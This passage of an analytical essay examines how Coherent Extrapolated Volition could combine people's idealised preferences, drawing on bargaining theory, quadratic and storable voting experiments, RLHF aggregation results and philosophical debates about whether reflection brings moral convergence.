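The simplest repair is to choose a different disagreement point. Using everyone's worst outcome worked well for the activists but would work very badly here. The worst outcome for the 99% is hell, so almost anything counts as a great gain for them. The fanatics' worst outcome is the others' best future, so that future counts as hardly any gain for them. With Yudkowsky's numbers, Nash's formula gives the fanatics the entire future, whether they value it at half as much as hell or at 1.25%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found a similar danger for moral theories, where a view with 1% of the influence can win outright if disagreement would be far worse for everyone else than for its own supporters.

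Doing nothing is a better baseline. If it is worth 0 to both sides, the fanatics get 1% of the future, the same as their share of the population, and how much they want to hurt others no longer affects the result. But this baseline favours people who are already comfortable. Suppose Anna and Ben have equal influence and 10 units to divide, and without a deal Anna would have 8 and Ben nothing. Nash's formula splits the remaining 2 equally, so Anna gets 9 and Ben gets 1. Coherence would then depend partly on how well each person would do without a deal, which has nothing to do with how clear or strong their wishes are. It is also hard to say what doing nothing means, because if this AI stays idle, somebody may build another.

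We could drop the lottery and let the largest bloc win, but then a 51% majority could again do whatever it liked to everyone else.

### Leaving nobody worse off

Another repair keeps the random-dictator baseline but lets the delegates vote only for *Pareto improvements*, changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Hell is no longer an option, so the fanatics can't use it to extract anything.

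*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* objects that in a population of billions, anything a powerful AI did, even doing nothing, would make things worse for someone, so no option would be permitted. A natural reply is that an AI with vast resources could compensate people. Suppose a fanatic loses 1 whenever a heretic gets a cake and gains 1 for each cake of his own. The AI could give nine heretics one cake each and the fanatic ten, and everyone would be better off.

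Bargaining works only if fanatics will accept something in exchange for sparing heretics. Someone who thinks it an outrage for an AI to spare them may prefer a world with no such AI, whatever else it offers. Extrapolation might change many fanatics' minds, but if even one remains unmoved, and even one heretic refuses to be punished, no option will satisfy both. Bargaining would also give a veto to people whose wishes aren't malicious, such as a tyrant who would rather keep his power.

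Giving everyone a veto would replace coherence with unanimity. It wouldn't matter whether 10% or 60% of people wanted something, or how much they cared, because a single clear-headed person who stood to lose from it could block it. If the designers decided to ignore some objections as unreasonable, they would need a rule for deciding which, and this would bring back the problem they hoped bargaining would solve.

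### A say over preferences about yourself

Cederborg prefers to change which wishes enter the bargain. Under his rule, the AI considers a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The same rule protects everybody else. The fanatics can still want to punish Steve, but their delegates can't put this to a vote, so Steve's delegate doesn't need to make concessions to stop them. Harsanyi would have asked the theorist to identify and exclude malice, whereas Cederborg mostly leaves the decision to the person targeted. He presents giving people this influence over preferences about them as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

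It can be hard to say whom a preference is about. The activists' wish that nobody should hunt concerns animals, but it also concerns hunters, who may not approve. If hunters can exclude it, the rule undoes the case that made bargaining attractive. The exception for well-being could admit too many preferences, since some persecutors have sincerely believed they were saving their victims' souls. More knowledge might correct that belief, but then Steve's safety would again depend on the outcome of the extrapolation.

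*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that no AI that simply does what a group wants can give each person a say over preferences about themselves. In its example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to remain someone who likes it. Everybody else wants the AI to alter him so that he doesn't, and they all feel equally strongly. Nobody has any wider views about autonomy or about obeying the group. According to the argument, an AI that follows the group must alter Dave, but an AI that gives him that say must leave him alone.

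The example shows that the two aims conflict. A real group might well want everyone to have such a say, though, and an AI that followed the group's wishes would then leave Dave alone, but only for as long as the group wanted this. If the designers build the protection in from the start, even Dave's mildest objection overrides the strongest wishes of eight billion people about his knuckles. The AI would then use coherence to decide only the questions this protection leaves open, and the designers would have to settle the protection's limits before anyone bargained.

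## Can strength be observed without rewarding exaggeration?

Points and bargains can respond to strength of preference only if somebody knows how much people care. A superintelligent AI might read this from people's minds, but a human official would have to ask, and anyone who answers has a good reason to exaggerate.

The three juice drinkers could rate each juice from 0 to 10, with the higher total winning. Two of them honestly give apple 6 and orange 5. The third, who can't stand apple, gives it 0 and gives orange 8, so orange wins by 18 to 12. But if one of the first two exaggerates, giving apple 10 and orange 0, apple wins by 16 to 13. If all three exaggerate as much as they can, apple wins by 20 to 10, and each of them has in effect cast one ordinary vote.

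This system is known as score voting. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) describes its votes as "free", because voters give up nothing by choosing an extreme rating. Real elections seldom measure how much people care, and the risk of exaggeration is a good reason not to. If everyone exaggerated, the scores would only show how many people supported each option. If only some people did, they would take influence from honest voters.

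CEV avoids rewarding exaggeration by assuming that the AI infers how strongly people feel from what it knows about their minds, instead of asking them. People could still try to change what the AI will find, for instance by making themselves angrier about zoos before it starts, though extrapolation might undo anger adopted for that purpose.

Without such an AI, economists have looked for voting rules that penalise exaggeration. Trials of these rules also give some evidence of how often strength of preference would change a result.

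### Charging people for changing the result

One approach is to make people pay for the losses their votes impose on others. Suppose Anna and Ben each value apple juice at $1 more than orange, while Lucy values orange at $5 more than apple. Orange wins by 5 to 2, and Lucy pays $2, which is the total Anna and Ben lose because she took part. If she claimed that orange was worth $50 more to her, she would still win and still pay $2. If it was worth only $1.50 more to her, she could win by exaggerating, but she would pay $2 for a gain of $1.50.

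People acting alone therefore do best by being honest, but people who collude can gain by exaggerating. If Anna and Ben each claim that apple is worth $100 more, apple wins. Neither has to pay, because apple would have won on the other's claim alone. Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, list collusion among the known weaknesses of such schemes, along with bankruptcy and the difficulty of getting people to take part if the payments have to balance. Payments also give richer people more influence.

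### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella developed *storable votes*, which need no money. People vote on several proposals at once and have some extra votes to use where they like. In the simplest version, everyone casts one vote on each proposal and adds a single bonus vote to one of them. With only one bonus vote, a voter can't claim to care especially about every proposal.

Casella and Sanchez set out a formula for how much this helps. Take four proposals, and let the strength of each person's preference on each be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average strength is 0.5, but the strongest of a person's four preferences averages 0.8. If the bonus vote goes there, and counts the same as an ordinary vote, the benefit relative to majority rule is

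(4 × 0.5 + 0.8) / (5 × 0.5) = 1.12

Storable votes improve on tossing a coin by 12% more than majority rule does. This calculation assumes that people's preferences are independent and that neither side tends to feel more strongly than the other. People gain because they win a little more often on what matters most to them and lose a little more often on the rest.

The best strategy gets complicated when voters have many votes to allocate, but voters may not need to find it. In Casella, Gelman and Palfrey's laboratory tests, described in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, people cast more votes on decisions they cared about more. They didn't follow the theoretically best strategies, yet the results were nearly as good as the theory predicted.

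### Quadratic voting

Under *quadratic voting*, people buy votes with credits, and *v* votes on one issue cost *v*² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, and ten cost 100. If everyone has 100 credits, 10 people who spend everything on one issue together cast 100 votes and defeat 60 people who cast one vote each.

The 60 have spent only 1 credit each, so they could easily win if they cared a little more. If each bought two votes for 4 credits, they would have 120 votes. The table shows how the price of votes affects this contest if people can buy fractions of a vote.

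| Price of *v* votes | Votes 100 credits buy | Total for the 10 | Credits each of the 60 needs to tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* | 100 | 1,000 | 16.7 |
| *v*² | 10 | 100 | 2.8 |
| *v*³ | 4.6 | 46 | 0.5 |

The argument for squaring concerns the cost of the next vote. When you already have *v* votes, a little more of a vote costs about 2*v* times as much as that fraction. Let *u* be how much you would gain from winning, and *q* the chance that one more vote changes the result. You should keep buying until the cost of more votes matches the expected benefit:

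2*v* = *q* × *u*, which means *v* = *q* × *u* / 2

If *q* is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care, and the side with the greater total strength wins. If the price were *v*³, people would buy votes in proportion to the square root of *u*, which is the same damping that produced cycles for Paul, Rosa and Jim. If the price were *v*, people would have no reason to stop at a moderate number.

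The economist Glen Weyl and the statistician Steven Lalley worked out the theory for votes bought with money in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014). They found that *q* isn't the same for everyone when all voters choose their best strategies, but they proved that the outcome still approaches the one with the greatest total utility as the number of voters grows. Their result requires people's preferences to be independent. It also requires voters to know how preferences are distributed in the population, but not what any particular person wants.

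Real voters may behave quite differently. Kaplow and Kominers (2017), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, expect social and psychological forces to matter much more than strategic calculation. If you have $100 at stake and one more vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, the formula implies that you should buy 0.00005 of a vote. Even a slight enjoyment of voting or sense of duty would outweigh that incentive.

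Collusion is a problem here too, because it can make a well-organised group look as though it cares far more than it does. In an example from *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020), a voter with four coins can buy two votes by herself. If she secretly gets four people who don't care about the issue to cast one vote each for her, the same four coins buy four votes. With 100 credits and 100 willing helpers, she could have 100 votes instead of 10.

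Quadratic voting also favours the rich. Suppose a millionaire and a cleaner care equally about a proposal, but a dollar matters 100 times as much to the cleaner. If the cleaner spends $1 on one vote, the millionaire should spend $10,000 on 100 votes. The legal scholar Eric Posner and Weyl argue in *Voting Squared* (2015) that quadratic voting should make politics fairer. The squared price does limit what money can buy, since $10,000 would buy 10,000 votes at a flat price of $1, but the millionaire still has 100 times the cleaner's influence.

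Giving everyone the same number of credits removes this advantage but, as with the activists' 100 points, it also hides how strongly people feel overall. If Rosa's preferences on two issues have strengths of 3 and 4, she does best to cast 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, which uses 36 + 64 = 100 credits. If Jim cares ten times as much about both, with strengths of 30 and 40, he casts exactly the same votes. Equal credits amount to the equal-variance normalisation, applied to all possible combinations of results.

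They also recreate the problem of Bob, the single-minded voter, in a milder form. On a ballot with 100 issues, a voter who cares about only one casts ten votes on it, while another who cares equally about all 100 casts one vote on each. The 10 people who beat the 60 may feel very strongly about the issue, or they may just not care about anything else on the ballot.

### Four California propositions

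Casella and Sanchez tested both systems on real political questions. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and asked about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the November ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual teaching, reporting illegal immigrants, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large bonds. Each person said how they would vote, then divided 100 points among the propositions by importance.

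After Casella and Sanchez removed unusable responses, 306 people remained who had used storable votes, with one bonus vote each, and 313 who had used a simplified version of quadratic voting. The second group could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5, or a single vote worth 2. Casting fewer votes made each one stronger but reduced their total weight.

Neither system changed any result. The closest contest was in the quadratic-voting group, where the immigration proposition failed by 136 to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. In the other group, supporters of the proposition were in the minority but gave it more points in total than its opponents did. This was the only case where weighing strength should have reversed the outcome, but the proposition still lost because its opponents used more of their bonus votes on it.

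To see how often results might change, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random samples from each group's answers and reran the votes under several assumptions about how people use them. On average, a minority won at least one of the four propositions in 35% of the samples with storable votes and 30% of those with quadratic voting. If a minority won only one proposition in each of those samples, counting strength of preference changed about 8% of all the individual decisions.

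The figure is probably too high for ordinary decisions, because Casella and Sanchez chose propositions that looked close and that some people felt strongly about. Results from samples of about 300 people also vary more by chance than results from an electorate of millions. Majority rule and these systems would probably agree on most questions, as we would expect if strong feelings are spread fairly evenly across both sides.

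Minority victories weren't always an improvement. Measured by the points people had assigned, total welfare fell in 11% of the storable-vote samples where a minority won something, and in 31% of the quadratic ones. One reason may be that 40% of people in the quadratic group chose the single heavy vote, when in theory only 24% should have. Both systems still did better than majority rule on average, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

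### Credits in opinion surveys

Surveys can test whether credits measure strength better than an ordinary rating scale, even when no decision depends on the answers. Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, randomly assigned American voters to three groups. The first group, of 1,095 people, rated ten policies on a seven-point scale from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". The second, of 1,048, spent 100 credits on votes for or against the same policies, and the third, of 1,055, did both. A private company designed both versions of the survey.

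People revised about 35% of their answers when they used credits, but only 8% on the rating scale. Among those who used both methods, 13% gave the strongest possible rating on at least eight of the ten policies, while only 7% cast three or more votes on that many. People who cast more votes for a policy were also more likely to ask how they could take action on it. The budget may have created some of the opinions it measured. Surprisingly few people gave a policy no votes, and Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some were using up spare credits.

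Asking for information takes almost no effort, so it is weak evidence that someone cares. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) used a better test in a survey of 3,551 Americans. They entered all respondents in a lottery and let them promise part of any winnings to groups on either side of the debates about guns and immigration. Votes bought with credits predicted these donations better than ordinary ratings did. Four months later, some of the respondents could write to their senators about abortion and the minimum wage, and credits again seemed to predict their effort better. But the sample for these later tasks was too small to show that credits predicted effort better than a rating scale with an added question about personal importance.

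The survey also shows that rating scales can hide differences in how strongly people care about an issue. Most people strongly supported equal pay for women and men, so their ratings looked much the same. When people had to spend credits, women were more likely than men to cast many votes for it. But Cavaillé and colleagues warn that two people who each spend 9 credits on a policy may not care about it equally. Credits are most useful for finding out which issues matter most to each person.

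### Colorado's budget

In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting to choose among bills competing for about $40 million. The year before, each Democrat had picked 15 bills, but The Colorado Sun (2019) reported that this produced a "big blob" of bills with similar support. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, under quadratic voting 41 lawmakers each had 100 credits to spend on 107 bills. Nobody spent all their credits on one bill, and a bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin.

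Chris Hansen, who ran the experiment, was pleased that it separated the favourites from the rest. Its effect on what the state funded is much less clear. Hansen thought that many of the bills would have received money under any procedure, and party leaders still had a large role in the final choice. The state Senate ranked its bills instead of using quadratic voting, so the two chambers' lists can't show what the method contributed.

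Two of the session's most important measures, on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, received few votes. Hansen believed his colleagues were saving their credits because they expected these measures to go ahead anyway. If he was right, the votes reflected both how much lawmakers cared and how much difference they thought a vote would make, and an AI that took a low total for indifference would have badly misjudged how much they cared.

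Members voted anonymously, which Hansen thought protected them from pressure. But a conservative group sued, and the Denver District Court's *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024) held that anonymous quadratic voting fell under the state's open meetings law. The court did not object to quadratic voting itself, provided lawmakers voted openly. The Democrats replaced quadratic voting that spring with a system much like the one that had disappointed Hansen in 2018. Colorado Politics' *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* (2024) reports that each lawmaker could choose a fixed number of bills in each category, such as five tax credit bills.

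Voters need to know what their representatives are doing, so the court's concern is understandable. But lawmakers whose votes are public may spend their credits to impress supporters or lobbyists, which makes the votes a worse guide to what they want. CEV faces a similar conflict. An AI that reads people's preferences directly may get more honest answers than any ballot, but the public would struggle to check them.

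### What choices between two answers reveal

Companies often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people two answers and ask which is better, train a model to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the model scores highly. Each choice records which answer someone prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people disagree, the standard method ranks answers by a Borda count, meaning the average share of comparisons each answer wins. In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from richer families. If 80% of users slightly prefer other content to information about grants for poorer students, the grant information loses 80% of those comparisons, however badly the other 20% need it. People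 who understand the method can also gain by misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person's preferences decide the outcome, so the result need not reflect how strongly anyone else feels.

Choices can reveal strength of preference because people choose less consistently when they barely prefer one answer (*ResponseRank*, 2025). But populations with very different utilities can produce identical comparisons (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. If each person makes one comparison, and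 someone with the strongest possible preference chooses their favourite 99.3% of the time, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5. For some populations, then, even the best method achieves only about 40% of the possible average utility. The standard method can do much worse, especially when the company also keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) tested a method that learns a separate policy for each group, using coffee ratings hidden from the learner. The method had the lowest estimated distortion in every group studied, but it had to know which group each person belonged to. All these methods use people's present preferences, not idealised ones. If students would choose differently after learning how college grants work, more comparisons from students who haven't learned this wouldn't reveal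 it.

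## What happens if idealised people still disagree?

If everyone's idealised preferences favoured the same option, it wouldn't matter which rule we used to combine them. That option would win any majority vote and have the highest total strength of preference. Nash's bargaining formula would choose it too, since nobody could do better.

Agreement doesn't have to be perfect for the two rules to give the same answer. If 99.9% of people agree, the remaining 0.1% have to care more than 999 times as much, on average, before adding up strengths of preference gives a different answer from majority rule. So the choice of rule matters mainly where idealisation leaves a sizeable group in disagreement. Philosophers have argued for decades about how often that would happen.

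### The hope that reflection brings agreement

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (2024) revisits a well-known defence of convergence from his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held there that an outcome is desirable only if everybody would want it once their beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Such people would have no false beliefs, would have imagined their options vividly, and would have worked their desires into a general and coherent set. Smith also required them to agree because he wanted morality to be objective. Without that requirement, two people could meet all the other conditions and still want opposite things, so what is desirable would differ from person to person.

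The blog post *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) describes an analogy Smith used to support this hope. We think we can know some truths, such as those of mathematics, by reflection alone. Smith suggests that such beliefs are true because we would all arrive at them if we made our beliefs as informed, coherent and unified as possible. He thinks that if we expect this process to make people's beliefs converge, we have just as much reason to expect it to make their desires converge.

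The analogy seems weakest where people have nothing to correct. If two people disagree about a sum, we can usually find the line where one of them made a mistake, but if one person loves solitude and another loves crowds, there may be no mistake.

*Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999) discusses at length Smith's answer to simple differences in taste. Smith prefers beer and you prefer wine, but you can both agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar. Smith treats the preference as part of a person's circumstances, like living near the bar. Rational people could then agree about what to do in every set of circumstances, even though their tastes differ.

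David Sobel thinks this deals well with tastes but not with ideals, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach, but would be happy to eat it if he came to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he someday wants to be. Rational people would have to share ideals to agree fully, and they would have to agree about which of their preferences are only tastes. Sobel points out that people disagree about this even with fashion. Some want to dress well even if they stop caring about it, while others would then dress however they liked.

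This distinction matters for CEV. An AI can satisfy different tastes by giving people different drinks, but it can't satisfy someone who thinks zoos are cruel by letting her stay away while other people keep them.

Sobel also asks how specific the agreement has to be. Perhaps all rational people want to live a good life and avoid mistakes, but an AI could hardly act on that. Agreement on anything as specific as playing a particular Rolling Stones album very loudly would be astonishing. If we kept moving to vaguer descriptions whenever people disagreed, we could always claim they had converged.

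*The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's requirement also calls for unanimity, so a single fully rational person with no desire to act morally would give us reason to doubt that there are any moral facts. CEV is much less fragile, because one such person among eight billion would barely change the balance. Yudkowsky doesn't need Smith's theory to be true, as long as large numbers of people would agree about some important things.

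Sobel also rejects Smith's view that we have no real reasons for action unless rational people would all converge. He finds it coherent to think that his own optional projects give him reasons that they don't give anyone else. If he is right, two groups may still disagree after reflection without either having made a mistake. An AI would then need some way of weighing what each side wants, since it couldn't settle their dispute by finding out who was wrong.

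Smith now says that his 1994 argument does not work. He still thinks morality is objective, but he now argues for this from what it is to be an agent. Even if the new argument succeeds, it concerns what morality requires of everybody, and people may not want to do what it requires.

### Which ideal self?

So far we have assumed that each person has one idealised self, whose preferences we can look up. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that we cannot workably identify a person's well-being with what they would want if fully informed. Rosati (1995) raises two objections to the same approach in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*.

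Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, describes one objection, which is that people might not care what their fully informed selves wanted. Suppose a man freely points out his friends' faults without knowing how much this hurts them. His fully informed self would need empathy that he lacks to understand that hurt fully. That self might urge him to stop, but he might have no more reason to listen than someone who hates chocolate has to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover recommends it.

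Rosati's other objection is that the advisor may be impossible. Someone might be choosing between a life of close attention to other people's feelings and a life of cheerful obtuseness. A person would have to be sensitive to fully appreciate the first and insensitive to fully appreciate the second. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change personality so completely that they would have no settled character from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine. He also notes that her objections don't apply to a theory based on what a person would want after learning everything *they* are capable of learning.

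Such a theory could still give several answers, because what we learn first affects how we respond to what we learn next. Someone who spends ten imagined years in a monastery and then ten in politics may find politics unbearably noisy, while in the opposite order she may find the monastery unbearably dull. We could make her forget each life before she tries the next, but she has to remember something of both to compare them.

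The order in which people hear arguments could also determine what most people want. Suppose that 30% of people end up supporting zoos whatever they hear first, 30% end up opposing them, and the other 40% stick with whichever side's arguments they hear first. Then 70% will support zoos if the AI begins with the case for them, and 70% will oppose zoos if it begins with the case against. Whoever chooses the order therefore decides which side gets what looks like a solid majority.

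In CEV's terms, the 40% have a lot of spread, which the AI should detect by trying both orders. Yudkowsky has said that when an extrapolation could reach more than one outcome, the AI should keep acceptable paths to each outcome open and not try to choose between them. This is a sensible answer to the problem of order, but it means that careful extrapolation may find less agreement than hasty extrapolation would.

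### Agreement about the easy things

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes a more recent case against expecting people to converge. It accepts that much moral disagreement today comes from disagreement about facts. Two people may differ about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. A superintelligent AI could help greatly with such disputes.

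But MacAskill and Moorhouse think our present agreement is a poor guide to the future. Nearly everybody values health and wealth, partly because they are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology has supplied plenty of both, people have to decide what they want them for. Someone who values pleasure above all might choose undifferentiated bliss, which someone who wants to carry out ambitious plans would consider a wasted life.

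They compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever way they go. If they walk a hundred miles, a small difference in direction can leave them very far apart. The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards a common destination, whereas Smith hoped that reflection would do this. Still, it is a useful reminder that people who agree before they have thought much may not agree afterwards.

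People who share a moral theory might still disagree. Two people could both decide that only pleasure matters, but disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brain produce it most efficiently. The idealising process also leaves choices open, such as how much weight to give first intuitions and how far to move from them. According to Forethought's essay, if there is no objectively correct process, there is no reason to expect people who start in different places to make all these choices in the same way.

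This seems convincing about exact agreement, which is what MacAskill and Moorhouse are discussing. They ask whether people would converge closely enough to bring about a future nearly as good as possible, and they think that only a narrow range of futures would count. CEV can work with less agreement than that. People who disagree about the best use of distant galaxies may all agree that an AI shouldn't kill anybody.

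Their essay also suggests that some existing agreement came from pressure. In the nineteenth century the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy, and the American government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the Church's president reported a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. This complicates the condition that people should have "grown up farther together". An extrapolation that includes social influence may bring people closer to agreement because they have heard better arguments, or because the weaker group has learned to conform. The AI would have to tell these apart, since both would look like coherence.

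MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade between people who have only partly converged. Suppose most people want a pleasant and fairly ordinary society, while a smaller group wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the smaller group all the other galaxies we can reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Majority rule might not produce this arrangement, because the majority could ban something it doesn't much value even though a minority values it enormously.

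Trade works less well when people want the same thing for incompatible purposes. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but follow different gods, and Claudia cares about the environment. Annie may find it easier to trade with Claudia than with Bob, even though her values look more like Bob's.

### What discussion can change

The deliberative polls described earlier offer a small real-world comparison. Discussion may help people to see the options along a common line, but they can still disagree about which option to choose, as we can see by returning to Maya, Tom and Lucy's cycle.

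Maya's order was moon, ring, present sky. Tom's was ring, present sky, moon. Lucy's was present sky, moon, ring. Suppose that after a long talk they all see the question as how much to change the sky, with the ring as the moderate choice. Lucy still likes the present sky best, but now prefers the ring to the moon. Tom and Lucy then favour the ring over the moon, and Maya and Tom favour it over the present sky, so the ring beats each alternative by two to one. The cycle has gone, although all three still have different favourites.

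So discussion can make majority rule work better without producing anything like coherence. The choice of rule also still matters. If Lucy prefers the present sky to the ring with a strength of 5, and Maya and Tom each prefer the ring with a strength of 1, adding up strengths leaves the sky as it is, while majority rule chooses the ring.

These polls fall far short of idealisation. People talk for a few days at most and go home with the same memories, loyalties and powers of reasoning they had when they arrived, no closer to being the people they wished to be. A thousand more years of thought might resolve their remaining disagreements or undo any agreement they reached. But the polls have one advantage over any extrapolation, because we can ask the participants whether they accept the result.

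### Acting only where people agree

CEV doesn't require people to agree about everything, and Yudkowsky says it doesn't force their volitions to cohere. He expects some disagreements to disappear because they rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses that people wish were weaker. But he accepts that humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense, and he thinks it would be a serious error to make an AI produce a confident answer anyway.

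In Yudkowsky's later account, the AI would protect people from being turned into paperclips but leave their pizza toppings alone. If it found no agreement even about the paperclips, he would suspect that the programmers had defined "extrapolated volition" badly. After all, you can help a crowd of starving people by giving them pizza with toppings they like, whatever else they disagree about.

This reply uses vague agreement sensibly. We can infer from everyone's wish not to starve that we should bring food, even if we can't infer which topping they want. Sobel's worry about agreement that is too thin applies only when no particular action follows from the agreement.

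If the extrapolation fails to cohere, the programmers may try again with a slightly different definition. In 2004 Yudkowsky was willing to let the AI vary how far it extrapolated people and try the steps in two different orders. The AI was to look only for coherence and stop at the first satisfactory answer. He wanted to keep this search small because people who can try many definitions may find one that gives the result they want.

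The later account adds that after a dozen attempts, the version that passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Suppose, for illustration, that every version is flawed and each has a 10% chance of passing because its flaws are hidden. The chance that at least one passes is then 27% after three attempts (1 − 0.9³) and 72% after twelve (1 − 0.9¹²).

### Doing nothing isn't neutral

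Leaving people alone is easy with pizza because everyone can have a different one. It is harder when everyone has to share one outcome. If people disagree about whether to cage chimpanzees and the AI therefore does nothing, the chimpanzees stay caged, and the people who want that get their way even if they don't outnumber their opponents. Yudkowsky himself lists caging chimpanzees among the ordinary practices that our descendants might regard as crimes.

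The same is true of power in general. Suppose half a country wants to redistribute its land and the other half doesn't. An AI that waits for agreement leaves the land with its present owners, who then have no reason to agree to anything. Inaction also favoured the well-off when we considered it as a baseline for bargaining.

"Doing nothing" and "keeping options open" can also conflict. Suppose some people want to dismantle the Moon for its metal and others want to keep it. If the AI does nothing, the miners can dismantle the Moon, and keeping it will no longer be possible. To keep the option open, the AI has to stop the miners, who then don't get what they want for as long as the disagreement lasts.

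CEV seems to favour keeping options open in a case like this, since people could still dismantle the Moon later but couldn't put it back. Yudkowsky also made it easier to block things than to bring them about. But if the miners needed the metal to save a billion lives this year, protecting the Moon would close off the option of saving those people.

Sometimes an AI has to choose. Something like Yudkowsky's coin flip over the juice might be fairer than always leaving things as they are, because it would give the opponents of cages some chance of winning. But a coin flip ignores how much people care, so it may be a poor way to settle a question on which one side has far more at stake. To improve on it, we have to go back to weighing people's preferences.

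### When most people are selfish

Disagreement is more frightening if the majority agrees on something bad. In 2004 Yudkowsky asked what would happen if, even after extrapolation, only 20% of people cared about being nice and the other 80% were selfish. As we saw, the 80% might let people torture innocent beings on their own computers. They might also remove the 20% from the extrapolation, or make sure that the 20% grew up selfish too. He calls this a real possibility under CEV as he then understood it.

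Strength of preference can help the 20% only if the majority doesn't care very much. In the toy formula, suppose everybody has a strength of 10 and nobody is muddled. The majority scores 8 and the minority scores 2, or 4 if opposition counts double. The minority would need a strength of 40 to match the majority, or 20 with the double weight. Under a rule that adds up strengths, a 51% majority with a faint wish to hurt people loses to victims who care a great deal. But an 80% majority that also cares strongly wins under both that rule and majority rule.

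Once the 80% had removed or changed the dissenters, the next extrapolation would find almost perfect agreement. High coherence may therefore mean that people have come to agree, or that a majority has removed or changed those who did not.

In a later version with a larger majority, Yudkowsky imagines that 90% of people would endorse a world where they have rights themselves but may create artificial people and hurt them. He stipulates that they would get so much out of being "God-Emperors" that they would outweigh the minority's objection even in a bargaining parliament. Each member of the other 10% would have to care nine times as much as each member of the majority to balance them in the toy formula, or four and a half times as much if opposition counted double.

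Adding up strengths of preference protects people from a cruel majority only if their own preferences are counted. Suppose 90 out of 100 people each want to own ten artificial victims, with a strength of 5, and the other ten people object with a strength of 10. The majority wins by 450 to 100, because the victims, who have the most to lose, don't exist yet and so have no say. If we also counted the 900 victims, each objecting with a strength of 10, the total against would rise to 9,100.

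But counting everyone who might exist would be risky, because anybody could then gain influence by planning to create a vast number of minds that agreed with them. CEV starts with people who are alive now and lets them decide whether anyone else should count. This works well if the living are kind, but here we are supposing that most of them aren't.

The majority might care less than the example assumes. If servants without feelings would please the 90 almost as much, being allowed real victims might be worth only 0.5 to each of them, and the objectors would win by 100 to 45. Society would probably be wealthy enough for everyone to have such servants. Forethought's essay notes that selfish wants usually weaken as people satisfy them, so a rich society might have more to spare for altruism.

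But some people may value having twice as many admirers or galaxies twice as much, without limit. The essay also estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth, yet give away only about $50 billion, or roughly 6%. So wealth alone doesn't seem to make people generous.

We don't know how likely any of this is. Yudkowsky guesses that most people wish to be better, but says his reasoning for this is worthless. He also argues that critics who call humanity rotten are judging it by a standard of decency that came from a human mind, so extrapolation has something to work with. This shows that some people have such a standard, but not that 80% of people would choose to live by it.

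### Rights that a majority can't remove

The obvious protection is to give everybody certain rights that no majority can take away. The 2004 paper includes an exchange about this with a reader, Christian Rovner, who was uncomfortable that the 80% might disenfranchise the 20%. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn what counts as an inalienable right only from people, because the answer isn't recorded anywhere else. He asked whether a small minority that recognises some right should have power over the majority of extrapolated people who don't.

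Rovner answered that the minority should have power only over themselves. Yudkowsky replied that this would already be a decision about how everyone must live. He feared that giving each person control over their own life from the start could not be undone if it turned out to be a mistake. A collective decision, he argued, could always give people individual control later. He was especially worried about infants, who might never grow into ordinary adults if an AI followed only what was already in their minds.

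He expected that humanity would probably adopt a bill of rights in the procedure that replaced CEV, and he predicted that the majority would later say these rights should never have depended on a vote. But he didn't trust himself to write the bill, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

This modesty is attractive, but his argument about reversibility is weaker than it looks, because a collective procedure can also make permanent mistakes. If the 80% remove the 20% from the extrapolation, the 20% can't vote themselves back in. The programmers have to choose between risking a permanent bad right and risking the permanent loss of a good one.

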